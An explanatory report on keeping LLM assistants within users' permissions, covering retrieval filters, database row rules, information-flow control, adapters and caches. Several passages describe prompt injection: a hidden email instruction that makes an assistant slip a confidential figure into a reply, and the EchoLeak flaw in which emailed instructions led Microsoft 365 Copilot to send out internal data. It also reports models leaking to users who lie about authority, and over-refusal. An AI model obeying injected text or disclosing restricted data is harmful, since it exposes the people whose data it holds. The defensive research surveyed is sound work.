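Repeating the permission check at each hop reduced the leak to zero on all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It also cut the prompt from about 110 items to 56 on ordinary questions, partly because the check rejects graph entries that have no owner. Thornton did not measure whether the answers became worse. A low enough limit on the total number of graph items also stopped the leak, but only because the search ended before it reached anyone else's documents.

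These figures count forbidden items in the prompt, which the model may or may not repeat. When Thornton gave several commercial models prompts containing such items, the measured share of leaked names in their answers ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the documents. Even a name alone may reveal too much. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph systems may leak less raw text than ordinary RAG but are much more vulnerable to extraction of entities and the relationships between them. In a hospital, the clerk could infer from a link between a patient and an oncologist that the patient probably has cancer, which the clerk should not know.

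A check at each hop still depends on correct labels. Thornton reports no leaks with up to 5% of labels wrong, but wrong labels aren't harmless in general. If the operation note is mislabeled "billing", a filter that relies on the label will admit it.

### Letting the database enforce the rule

Invoices and appointments usually sit in database tables. An assistant can answer questions about them by having the model write a query in SQL, the standard database language, and running it. The model may write a query that is too broad, either by mistake or because the clerk asked for too much. The safest arrangement lets the database decide what comes back:

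1. The application verifies the clerk's token and opens a database session under the clerk's own database role, instead of a service account that can read everything.
2. The model writes a query, and the application runs it in that session.
3. The database applies its row rules, which limit the records the role can see. A doctor's rule might admit only rows in which the doctor's identifier appears among the assigned doctors.
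4. The database applies its column rules. The billing role may read the patient number, date and amount, but not the diagnosis code.

If the model's query requests every appointment, the database returns only the rows the doctor may read. In PostgreSQL, a query that uses a forbidden column fails with an error, as does a query for "all columns" of a table that has one. The assistant then has to retry with a narrower query, but no data leaks. Neither the clerk's wording nor the model's competence affects what the role may read. Having a model judge whether a generated query is allowed is much less reliable, and a later section covers that method.

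Row rules can express roles directly. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the database joins a table of users and roles to a table of roles and permissions before it releases a patient record, much as RBAC combines user assignments (UA) with permission assignments (PA).

The protection fails if the session has the wrong role. In PostgreSQL, administrators bypass row rules, and table owners do too by default. The rules therefore won't apply to a developer who connects with the account that created the tables, even though they are in place. Applications also often reuse open connections to save time, so they must reset the user for each request and prevent the generated query from changing it.

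If the database also stores the vectors, the same rules can protect them. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, PostgreSQL applied its row rules after the similarity search. Forbidden rows never left the database, so a careless application could not expose them. But because the filtering happens after the search, a user with narrow access may still get few results or wait longer for them.

### Using a model as the filter

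All of these designs require labelled documents, but labelling is expensive, and many organisations have files that nobody has classified. This makes it attractive to use a language model to judge whether a question fits the user's role.

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built a system of this kind. It has five stages:

1. A model receives descriptions of the roles and a few examples, works out which roles might plausibly ask the question, and checks whether the user's role is among them.
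2. The application adds the role to the question before embedding it, which steers the search towards suitable documents.
3. A model writes an answer from the retrieved text and its own knowledge.
4. A smaller model checks that the retrieved text supports the answer.
5. The first model checks the answer against the user's role.

An administrator can change a role by rewriting its description in ordinary language, without retraining anything.

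One test used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each spell belongs to certain character classes. A wizard, for example, may ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. The best of four small models reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%. F1 combines precision (the share of blocked questions that should have been blocked) with recall (the share of questions that should have been blocked that actually were). An ordinary filter that matched the user's class to the spell's labels reached 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 93%.

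These scores look close, but they combine two very different kinds of error. The precision and recall that Lorenzo and colleagues report for the same model imply roughly these numbers:

| | ARBITER | Label filter |
|---|---|---|
| False permits, out of 261 forbidden questions | 24 | 5 |
| Over-refusals, out of 128 permitted questions | 35 | 32 |

ARBITER let through nearly five times as many forbidden questions as the label filter and refused slightly more permitted ones. A hospital could also largely avoid the causes of the label filter's errors. Some errors occurred because a similarity threshold discarded relevant documents. Others occurred because the models had learned the game's rules in training and answered from memory, which a model trained on public text could not do with a patient's diagnosis.

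A false permit rate of 9% is far too high for a security boundary. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, a clerk who asked in ten different ways would have about a 61% chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the chance could be lower because a model that refuses one wording may refuse most of the others. It could also be higher, because people learn from refusals and the test questions were ordinary requests, not attempts to get around the filter. Lorenzo and colleagues say that the gap may be unacceptable for classified documents or highly regulated finance.

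Other filters that have to infer permissions from language have similar problems. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a filter for confidential company projects whose recall fell to 74% when users left out the project's name, as people often do mid-conversation.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues the opposite, that a language model can't be trusted to decide who should receive a document. Its design places an ordinary rule-based gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate checks the user's role and relationship to the record against a policy written by an accountable authority. It doesn't process the text of the request, so the wording can't affect its decision. This seems the better basis for an access boundary. A model like ARBITER's could still be useful behind such a gate, where its mistakes could only block too much or let through something the rules already allow. It could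 also propose labels for unclassified files, which a person would then confirm.

### When the permissions were too broad to begin with

A filter can enforce permissions correctly and still give the clerk something that nobody meant to share. Suppose an HR officer saved a spreadsheet of doctors' pay in a folder open to all staff because a colleague needed it, then forgot about it. The clerk has had permission to read it ever since. In practice the file was safe, because the clerk would have had to know about the folder and open it. When the clerk asks the assistant what ward doctors earn, the spreadsheet is the best match, and the filter lets it through because its ACL grants access to all staff.

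This is usually called oversharing. The assistant grants no new access, but it removes the effort that used to limit the harm from careless permissions. None of the designs above prevents it, because all of them enforce the permissions as recorded. Passing on the clerk's identity correctly doesn't help either, because the clerk's permissions cover the file.

Tests of retrieval filters do not detect mislabelled documents. Thornton counts an item as leaked if it belongs to another tenant or carries a label above the user's clearance, so a pay file labelled as public would count as a correct result. Thornton labelled the Enron emails by keyword search, which made 92% of them public. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that labelled its own archive this way would probably leave some sensitive messages open to everyone.

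The review of file permissions therefore has to start before indexing. An organisation can list the files that very large groups may read, search them for pay, health and password data, and keep doubtful ones out of the index until an owner confirms that the access is correct. It can also run searches from a test account with the lowest permissions to see what the assistant finds. But many old files no longer have an owner, and leaving them all out would make the assistant less useful.

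Restricting the assistant more than the person is a sensible compromise. The clerk could still open anything in the shared folder, while the assistant would search only folders that someone has reviewed. Too many people would still have access to the pay spreadsheet, but the assistant would no longer use it to answer ordinary questions.

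## Who may receive an answer drawn from several sources?

A retrieval filter checks each document against the permissions of the person who asked. That is enough if nobody else sees the answer. But people forward answers, and assistants draft emails, post in group channels and save notes for later. An answer shared in these ways needs its own list of permitted readers.

### The intersection rule

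Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and tracks them through a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to language models. In one of their schemes, a document's label is the set of people who may read it, and text derived from several documents may go only to people who may read all of them:

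readers(answer) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are all the sources in the model's context. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The hospital's table of permissions then gives these results:

| Sources in the prompt | Who may receive the answer |
|---|---|
| Appointments and a diagnosis | Ward doctor |
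| Appointments and an invoice | Billing clerk |
| A diagnosis and an invoice | Nobody |

The best explanation of the March invoice uses both the invoice and the diagnosis, so under the hospital's rules nobody may receive it. The assistant can still explain the invoice to the clerk and the operation to the doctor, using a separate prompt for each. In a real hospital, somebody such as an auditor investigating a billing complaint would probably hold both permissions. The auditor could read the full explanation, but the assistant could not post it in the billing team's channel.

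The rule counts every source in the context, even one the answer doesn't seem to use, because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a prompt a model drew on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output must carry the restrictions of all the inputs.

### Why labels get stricter, and how to loosen them

An answer may go only to people allowed to read every source in the context, so the list of permitted readers can shrink as a conversation goes on but never grow. Security researchers call this label creep. Suppose the ward doctor asks about tomorrow's appointments, then about one patient's diagnosis, and then tells the assistant to let the billing clerk know that an appointment has moved to Thursday. The clerk may read appointments but not diagnoses, and the diagnosis is still in the context, so the rule blocks the message.

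Opening a new conversation clears the context, but information the assistant has saved to a file remains. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for AI agents, therefore stores each file's label with the file, where the agent's own commands cannot change it. *SPA* (2026) also tracks labels from one query to the next. When it displays a result, it checks each item separately and redacts only the forbidden ones, which preserves more of the answer than refusing it entirely.

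A system can also keep restricted text out of the context. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the application stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can call a tool to send the variable's contents to the doctor without reading them, so the conversation's label does not change.

When the model needs information from the hidden text, FIDES can pass the text to a second, isolated model that has no tools and may return only a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no. A policy can approve the release of that answer because it carries little information, at most one bit for a yes or no. This works well for "Does this email ask for a meeting?" but badly for "Does this patient have cancer?", where the answer itself is the secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers can also distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). A hospital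 would therefore have to approve the questions as well as limit the size of the answers.

Another approach, described by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, is to identify the sources that influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone. If the appointment message is just as good without the diagnosis, the assistant can send that version to the clerk. This is fairly safe because the model writes the final text without the diagnosis in its prompt.

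*GIF* (2026) instead measures influence by testing how much a small change to a passage's numerical representation would shift the output. The assistant could then ignore the labels of passages with little influence. This seems a riskier basis for permissions, since a passage with little influence can still reveal a secret. *Sightline* (2026) makes this point about any method that drops labels, and argues that such a method must state how often it misses a real flow of information.

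### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and 36 more in which an attacker tries to take over the assistant through prompt injection. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. One policy stops untrusted text from triggering consequential actions, and another lets information go to a channel only if everyone on that channel may read it.

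Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant running on GPT-4o. With the checks on, none did. The share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows the price:

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
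| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks alone cut the share of Slack tasks completed from 93% to 20%, and hiding text in variables recovered less than half of the loss. The checks did not reduce completion of the travel tasks, because the tools there may run on untrusted text as long as no confidential data leaks. FIDES still completed fewer travel tasks than the ordinary assistant because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

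A better model helps with that. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would probably complete more. They would still fail some banking tasks that ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, because the policy forbids this.

These figures are better evidence about prompt injection than about the intersection rule, because in the tests FIDES hid text in variables only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. A hospital with many small groups of permitted readers could lose more or fewer tasks. The guarantee covers text that the assistant passes on directly, but not what an observer could work out from the order or timing of its actions.

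### When the answer goes to somebody else

Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox and files, and a filter confirms that Alice may read everything it finds. But Bob will read the reply, and he also wrote part of the prompt, because it includes his email.

*Position*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), shows how Bob can exploit this. In the paper's example, Bob's email contained an instruction that Alice could not see. The assistant followed it, retrieved a confidential business figure from Alice's files and put it in the draft reply, disguised as an innocent detail. Alice would see nothing wrong and send the reply. The paper gives only this one example and no success rate, so it shows that such a leak is possible but not how often it would happen.

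They argue that detecting malicious instructions in the input or secrets in the output cannot solve this. Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in the same words, and only the sender's identity would make that request legitimate. Detectors also catch only some attacks, so Bob can keep sending emails until one gets through.

Their alternative is to check everyone involved. Before the model reads a document, ordinary software confirms that both Alice and Bob may read it, along with anyone copied on the email. For a shared document, it checks everyone who can open the document. If somebody lacks permission, an assistant that sends emails by itself must leave the source out, while one that shows Alice a draft may ask for her consent. (The paper applies the same principle to fine-tuned models, which the next section covers.)

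This applies the intersection rule before the model writes instead of afterwards, which seems right for confidential data. The system doesn't need to recognise Bob's trick, because the figure never enters the prompt. The ACLs must still be correct, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that they can be wrong or out of date.

Limiting the assistant to sources Bob may read could make it much less useful, and the paper doesn't measure this effect. If Bob works for another company, he may have permission to read almost none of Alice's files, so the assistant would have little to draw on except their earlier emails. Asking Alice for consent helps only if she sees which source the assistant wants to use. The question "Use the revenue forecast in a reply about meeting dates?" would probably make her suspicious, while rereading the finished draft would not. If the assistant asks about every email,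 she may start approving requests without reading them.

### EchoLeak

The research group Aim Labs discovered a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats. The flaw showed that the danger extended beyond demonstrations. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that email along with internal material. The model then followed the instructions and put sensitive information into its reply, in a form that made the employee's browser send it out without the employee clicking anything.

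Microsoft's classifier for catching such instructions missed them because the email appeared to address the employee. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and required no action from customers. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

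Nothing in Ravia's account suggests that Copilot retrieved anything the employee was not allowed to read. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's authority on behalf of whoever wrote an email. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text from outside makes the model use privileged data from inside.

A participant check limited to the visible recipients would also have missed EchoLeak, because the employee was the only person in the conversation. To stop the leak, the software would have to count the author of every retrieved message as a participant, or treat the browser's outgoing connection as a channel with its own readers. Costa and colleagues' second policy covers channels, but by default they treat replies to the user as harmless and check only calls to tools. A hospital would therefore need to extend the check to the reply itself.

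In June 2026, after the patch, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw of the same general kind, which let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

### Group chats and shared memory

Everyone in a group chat sees the assistant's reply, so every member must be allowed to read it. If a doctor and a billing clerk share a channel, the assistant may use appointments there, but not diagnoses or invoices, because each of them can read only one of those. If someone joins later and can scroll back to earlier answers, the software should either check those answers against the new member's permissions or hide them.

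Many group assistants instead rely on the model to decide what to disclose. In the setting that *MuPPET* (2026) tests, the assistant belongs to one member and has that person's private memory in its prompt while it talks to the whole group. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models guard a confidential resource, such as a salary database, while several simulated users asked about it, some of them lying about their authority. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, which shows that a model can protect confidential information without over-refusing, though even its score is not a guarantee.

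The same problem can arise over weeks in an assistant whose memory is shared between users. If the assistant saves a note based on a diagnosis, only people allowed to read the diagnosis should be able to read the note. Otherwise, the clerk could later learn the diagnosis from a note with no apparent owner. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites research showing that ordinary, well-meant use can leak information between users, even without an attacker.

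*GateMem* (2026) tested this with long simulated histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households. In the hospital histories, for example, a relative may know the time of an appointment but not the test results. The table gives results for GPT-5.4:

| What the model received | Hospital: useful answers | Hospital: access violations | Office: useful answers | Office: access violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
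| The whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Search results | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Search results with access-policy data | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |

In the hospital, adding policy data to the search more than halved violations compared with plain search, but the assistant then properly answered barely a third of legitimate questions. Giving the model everything worked better, though it still broke the rules in about one case in ten.

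None of these methods strictly applies the intersection rule, which is hard to apply in this test because people state and change permissions in ordinary conversation, so there is no ready-made ACL. This probably explains why the results are so much worse than those of *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, where labelled memories and a filter kept every forbidden item out of the prompt. *AIM* (2026) similarly makes private memories unreachable for other users in the search index itself. But it must first classify each memory as private or shared, and a wrong classification would defeat the filter.

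### Shared caches

When an application caches finished answers, the simplest protection is to reuse each one only for the user who first received it, as *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes. But the application then finds fewer answers to reuse, so it pays for more model calls and responds more slowly. As a compromise based on the intersection rule, it could store each answer with its permitted readers and reuse it for any of them, so two clerks who may both read the same invoices could share an answer based on them.

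The service that runs the model has another cache. It can save the calculations it performs on the tokens at the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that the lookup depends on the text, not on who sent it. An unusually fast reply can therefore reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. The clerk may learn that a doctor was asking about a particular patient, and no ACL applies because the service hasn't given the clerk any document.

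A system cannot, in principle, hide the speed difference and keep its benefit. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) proves that any benefit a user can observe from shared content also reveals information about that content. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) concludes that only a separate cache for each user fully prevents the leak. This should, according to the paper, keep much of the saving, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Sharing a cache within one organisation still lets employees learn about each other's prompts.

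A model provider may also treat unrelated customers as a single "organisation". *CacheProbe* (2026) examined gateways, companies that resell access to many models. A gateway may send all its customers' requests through one account, so the provider does not separate them. At one gateway, OpenRouter, customers who supplied their own key to the model provider were properly separated again.

### Permitted facts that add up to a forbidden one

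The clerk may read both appointments and invoices. Suppose a patient has an appointment at the oncology clinic every three weeks, and the invoices list a drug that doctors use only for chemotherapy. The clerk asks the assistant to summarise the account, and the assistant adds that the patient appears to be undergoing treatment for cancer. The clerk is a permitted reader of every source, so the intersection rule allows the answer:

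clerk ∈ readers(appointments) ∩ readers(invoices), but clerk ∉ readers(diagnosis)

This is the inference problem. An ACL controls access to a document, but the assistant inferred the diagnosis without opening any record of it. The clerk is on the ACL of every document the assistant used, so enforcing those ACLs more strictly would not keep the diagnosis from the clerk.

The problem is much older than language models. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares it to tracker attacks on statistical databases, in which someone combines permitted statistics to obtain a protected figure. If the average pay of ten doctors is £80,000 and the average for nine of them is £78,000, the tenth earns (10 × £80,000) − (9 × £78,000) = £98,000. Database designers responded by auditing combinations of queries and adding random noise to the results. Neither method applies directly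 to an assistant that reasons in ordinary language across emails, files and tools.

An assistant makes inference easier because it is designed to combine sources. The clerk could always have compared the appointments with the invoices by hand, but would have needed a reason to look and enough medical knowledge to understand what the drug implied. The assistant supplies that knowledge and may state the conclusion without being asked. In GateMem's hospital tests of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, access failures often came from indirect inference and similar subtle overreach rather than direct requests for forbidden records.

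*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the problem unsolved in general and notes that people can also exploit it by splitting a forbidden request into harmless parts. The paper lists partial remedies. A system can record which sources contributed to each answer, so that an investigator can reconstruct a leak. It can also forbid certain combinations, such as a patient's clinic visits and drug names in the same prompt for a clerk. One monitor that tracks how pieces of data depend on each other raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

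A ban on combinations requires somebody to think of the dangerous ones in advance. The clerk could also ask about the clinic on Monday and the drug on Tuesday, so the system would have to keep a record of what it has told each user. That record wouldn't include what the clerk heard from a colleague. The hospital may do better to give clerks less detail. If invoices showed a general billing code instead of the drug's name, the assistant would have less to infer from, although the clerk would find it harder to answer a patient who disputes the charge.

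## How can knowledge learned in training be kept from some users?

The controls described so far keep forbidden documents out of the prompt, but they have no effect on facts the model learned in fine-tuning. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on two years of discharge letters so that it writes in the hospital's style. Training stores some of the letters' content in the weights, and the model uses the same weights to answer every user. When the clerk asks about the March invoice, the retrieval filter withholds the operation note, but the model may still name the operation because it learned of it from a discharge letter.

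Researchers have repeatedly extracted training text word for word from language models, and Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that larger models and larger training sets make memorisation worse. They add that a model can also leak information without copying it exactly. A model fine-tuned on a company's pay policies could paraphrase one of them for an employee outside HR, even one who only wanted help with an email. A program that searches answers for sentences from the training files would miss the paraphrase. Bhatt and colleagues rely on earlier extraction studies and don't measure how often ordinary questions bring out restricted facts, so the size of the risk for a hospital is unclear.

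### Differential privacy and unlearning treat every user alike

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much the result can depend on any one record. For two training sets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible trained models, it requires:

P(train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(train(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy and usually a less useful model. With ε = 1, one letter can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. But a patient with a long illness may appear in fifty letters, and the limit for all fifty together is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is no protection. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting large groups of related records in this way would make the model too poor to use.

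Differential privacy makes the model behave, for every user, almost as if it had never seen the record. Even perfect differential privacy would therefore not be access control, because it would hide the diagnosis from the doctor as well as the clerk.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Wybitul (2025) calls it non-contextual in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, because it removes a concept regardless of who is asking, and notes that many methods only mask the knowledge. Unlearning makes more sense when nobody should have the information any longer, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent.

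### Only users cleared for every training document

Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a user use a fine-tuned model only if that user is allowed to read every document in its fine-tuning data. This is the intersection rule from the previous section, applied to a model instead of an answer.

Under the rule, the model doesn't need to withhold any of its fine-tuning data from the user, because the user could have read the original files.

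If a company trains a model on all its documents, there may be no user with permission to read every one of them, and then nobody can use the model. The company therefore has to choose the documents and the users together. Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph that links each document to the users who may read it. A biclique is a group of documents and a group of users in which every document is linked to every user. A model trained on the documents in any biclique can be given to the users in it, because each of them may read all of those documents.

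Take four documents. A, B and C may read D1, A and B may read D2 and D3, and only A may read D4. The company has three main options:

| Users of the model | Training documents | Links |
|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| A and B | D1, D2, D3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A, B and C | D1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The biclique with the most links consists of A and B with D1 to D3, so C gets no model and D4 goes unused. Including more users generally means including fewer documents, and vice versa. Bhatt and colleagues call the two sides of this trade-off entity coverage and document coverage, using "entity" because an ACL can list a group as well as a person. A single model for the whole company could serve every user, but it could train only on documents that everybody may read.

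Counting links is a crude way to choose. If D4 holds the templates that matter most, a model for A alone might be more useful than the six-link option. A group of 300 clerks also counts as one entity, just as a single consultant does. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important users and documents, but leave this for future work.

Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Microsoft's method takes a shortcut:

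1. Take each distinct ACL as a possible set of users.
2. Collect every document that all of these users may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard results with too few users or documents, and keep the one with the largest product of the two.

In the example, the ACL of D2 supplies the set of A and B, and the method finds the six-link answer. The method can miss the best answer when no ACL matches the best set of users. If three documents had the ACLs {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}, the best answer would pair A and B with all three documents, for six links, but the method would find an answer with only three links. Bhatt and colleagues expect a match to be likely in companies, where a few sets of users often govern many documents. A miss makes the model less useful but not less secure, because every candidate is still a biclique. If an administrator has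 already decided who should use the model, the software can skip the search and select the documents that all of those people may read.

Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files, includes a first version of this method. According to Microsoft, the tuned model keeps the access lists of its training data, and the product checks them against the list of people who may use the model. Microsoft labels the product an early access preview.

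The rule is hard to apply when permissions change. If the owner of D2 removes B's access, the model still contains what it learned from D2, so B must lose access to the model or the company must train a new one without D2. Bhatt and colleagues leave this problem open. Because their rule covers everyone in a conversation, an assistant that drafts a reply to somebody outside the company should switch to a public model.

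### A separate adapter for each permission

The biclique method gives one model to some users and nothing to the rest. Adapters can serve more of them from a single base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, P and Q. With the adapter on, the model computes with:

W + PQ

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, P has 64 columns and Q has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. Switching the adapter off removes PQ and leaves exactly the original model.

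Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) use adapters for access control in *Permissioned LLMs*. They divide the data into security domains, each containing records that require the same credentials, and train one adapter per domain. Every batch of training text comes from a single domain and changes only that domain's adapter. When a user sends a question, the surrounding system authenticates the user, looks up the permitted domains and activates the matching adapters. The user can't edit the list of domains.

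They also define what correct enforcement means. Let S_u be the domains that user u may access, and W_s the parameters trained on domain s. A response is "relevant" to S_u if the model produced it using only these parameters, along with any that belong to no domain:

W(S_u) = the union of W_s over all s in S_u

Enforcement is correct if and only if every response to every user is relevant in this sense. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that their design satisfies this definition, assuming the system correctly identifies each user's domains and nobody can tamper with them.

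The definition covers only which weights were used, so a response can count as correct and still give the clerk restricted information. This could happen if the information was in the base model's original training data, or if somebody filed an operation note under billing. The proof therefore moves the risk to the labels and the routing. That is still an improvement, because an administrator can inspect a routing table but not a fact spread through billions of weights.

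### Users with several clearances

A ward doctor who also handles billing complaints needs access to two domains. Jayaraman and colleagues compare three ways to provide it. "Activate" switches on both domains' adapters and averages their effects while the model runs. "Merge" combines the trained adapters into one in advance. "Union" trains a new adapter on the data from both domains, and only users cleared for both may use it.

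To audit the results, they use two metrics, both of which run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning better separation. The utility gap index (UGI) compares scores on questions from one domain when its own adapter is active and when an unrelated one is:

UGI = average of |U(Sᵢ active) − U(Sⱼ active)|, for questions from Sᵢ

The domain distinguishability index (DDI) measures whether an auditor can tell the active adapter's training texts from texts of another domain. The auditor uses membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Success here indicates that the right adapter is active, though it would normally be a privacy failure. On the most common version of the score, 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

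The experiments used two models with seven to eight billion parameters and five datasets. With one active domain, the utility gap was clear on four datasets and reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It was close to zero on the fifth, PubMedQA, where an algorithm had split one collection of medical articles into ten artificial domains. The strongest attack reached a DDI of at least 0.99 on all five datasets.

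With two active domains, the choice of method made a large difference. These are the utility gaps in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on the four datasets with distinct domains:

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions on weapons and hacking) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

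The figures for Activate and Merge are low because the permitted adapters interfered with each other, so users got less from the data they were cleared for. Forbidden adapters still took no part in the answers, so the low figures don't indicate a leak. Activate degraded catastrophically beyond two domains. Union kept its advantage, but it needs an adapter for every combination of domains that any user is cleared for. Ten domains have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations. A hospital would need far fewer, though each new combination requires another training run. Jayaraman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't scale well beyond a handful of domains or support deep, overlapping hierarchies.

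The near-zero gap on PubMedQA is also a reason to treat the metric with caution, because withholding the right adapter barely changed the measured quality of the answers even though the adapters were separate. DDI is more sensitive to whether the routing works, but it doesn't measure how much a user could learn. It also varies a lot between designs. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later study of interference between adapters, reports an average DDI of only about 0.65 on three SimpleQA domains.

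### Comparing the adapter systems

Three other systems add a search step, so the choice of adapter depends on the question as well as the user's clearance. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patients' payments, and the finance officer's on payroll and supplies. *AC-LoRA* describes a chatbot for companies that works similarly. *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues) presents IBM's framework, which checks the user's token and role at a gateway before the question reaches the model.

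| System | Selection | Storage | Evidence on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapterSwap | The permitted adapter that best matches the question | At least one adapter per access category | Tests on four base models |
| AC-LoRA | Permitted adapters, with their responses weighted by similarity to the question | One adapter per permissioned dataset, plus the embeddings of its documents | On two datasets, as good as or better than other methods of mixing adapters |
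| IBM's framework | The permitted adapter that best matches the question, otherwise the base model | One adapter per domain, such as finance or HR | No measurements |

All three offer essentially the same guarantee, that an adapter the user isn't cleared for is not used to produce the answer. Venkatesh and colleagues write that unauthorised users cannot reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances", which is too strong, because a wrong role in the staff directory or a mistake in the policy would be enough to give them access. AC-LoRA's stored embeddings also need protection, as the vectors in a search index do.

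AdapterSwap has the most informative published figures. Fleshman and colleagues trained one adapter on each of 21 websites, then gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, so a lower value means better prediction. With Llama-2, perplexity was 2.4 when all adapters were available and 15.2 when the system withheld the one trained on the page's website. The other three base models showed the same pattern.

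Combining adapters worked badly here as well. For three of the four models, averaging the two best matches raised perplexity above the level seen when the user was denied the right adapter. Llama-2's rose to 19.5. Using only the best match avoids this, but the search picked the correct adapter only 69% to 81% of the time. For a user with several clearances, the system would have to predict which one the question needs. AC-LoRA may handle this better because it combines responses according to their similarity to the question.

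Adapters make deletion require much less computation. If a hospital must delete a patient's letters, it retrains only the adapter that was trained on them. Fleshman and colleagues put the size of such an adapter at less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters. That seems low for one of their experiments, which applied rank-64 adapters to every linear layer. Those adapters should come to roughly 2% of a seven-billion-parameter model, though even that is a small share to retrain.

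In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) train two models on documents with different access levels instead of choosing an adapter for each user. They combine the models' predictions with an average that stays close to the lower value, such as the harmonic mean. If one model gives a secret word a probability of 0.9 and the other, which was not trained on it, gives 0.001, the harmonic mean is about 0.002, so the secret is unlikely to appear. They report usefulness comparable to a model without protection. But the secret is also unlikely to appear for people entitled to it, so a doctor would still need retrieval to see a diagnosis.

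### Removable modules for dual-use knowledge

A hospital can keep its letters out of the base model because it does the fine-tuning itself. An AI company has a harder problem with dual-use information, such as knowledge of viruses that helps people make both vaccines and weapons, because the base model learns it from ordinary training text. The company could train a separate model for each group of customers, leaving out different texts each time, but training that many large models would cost too much.

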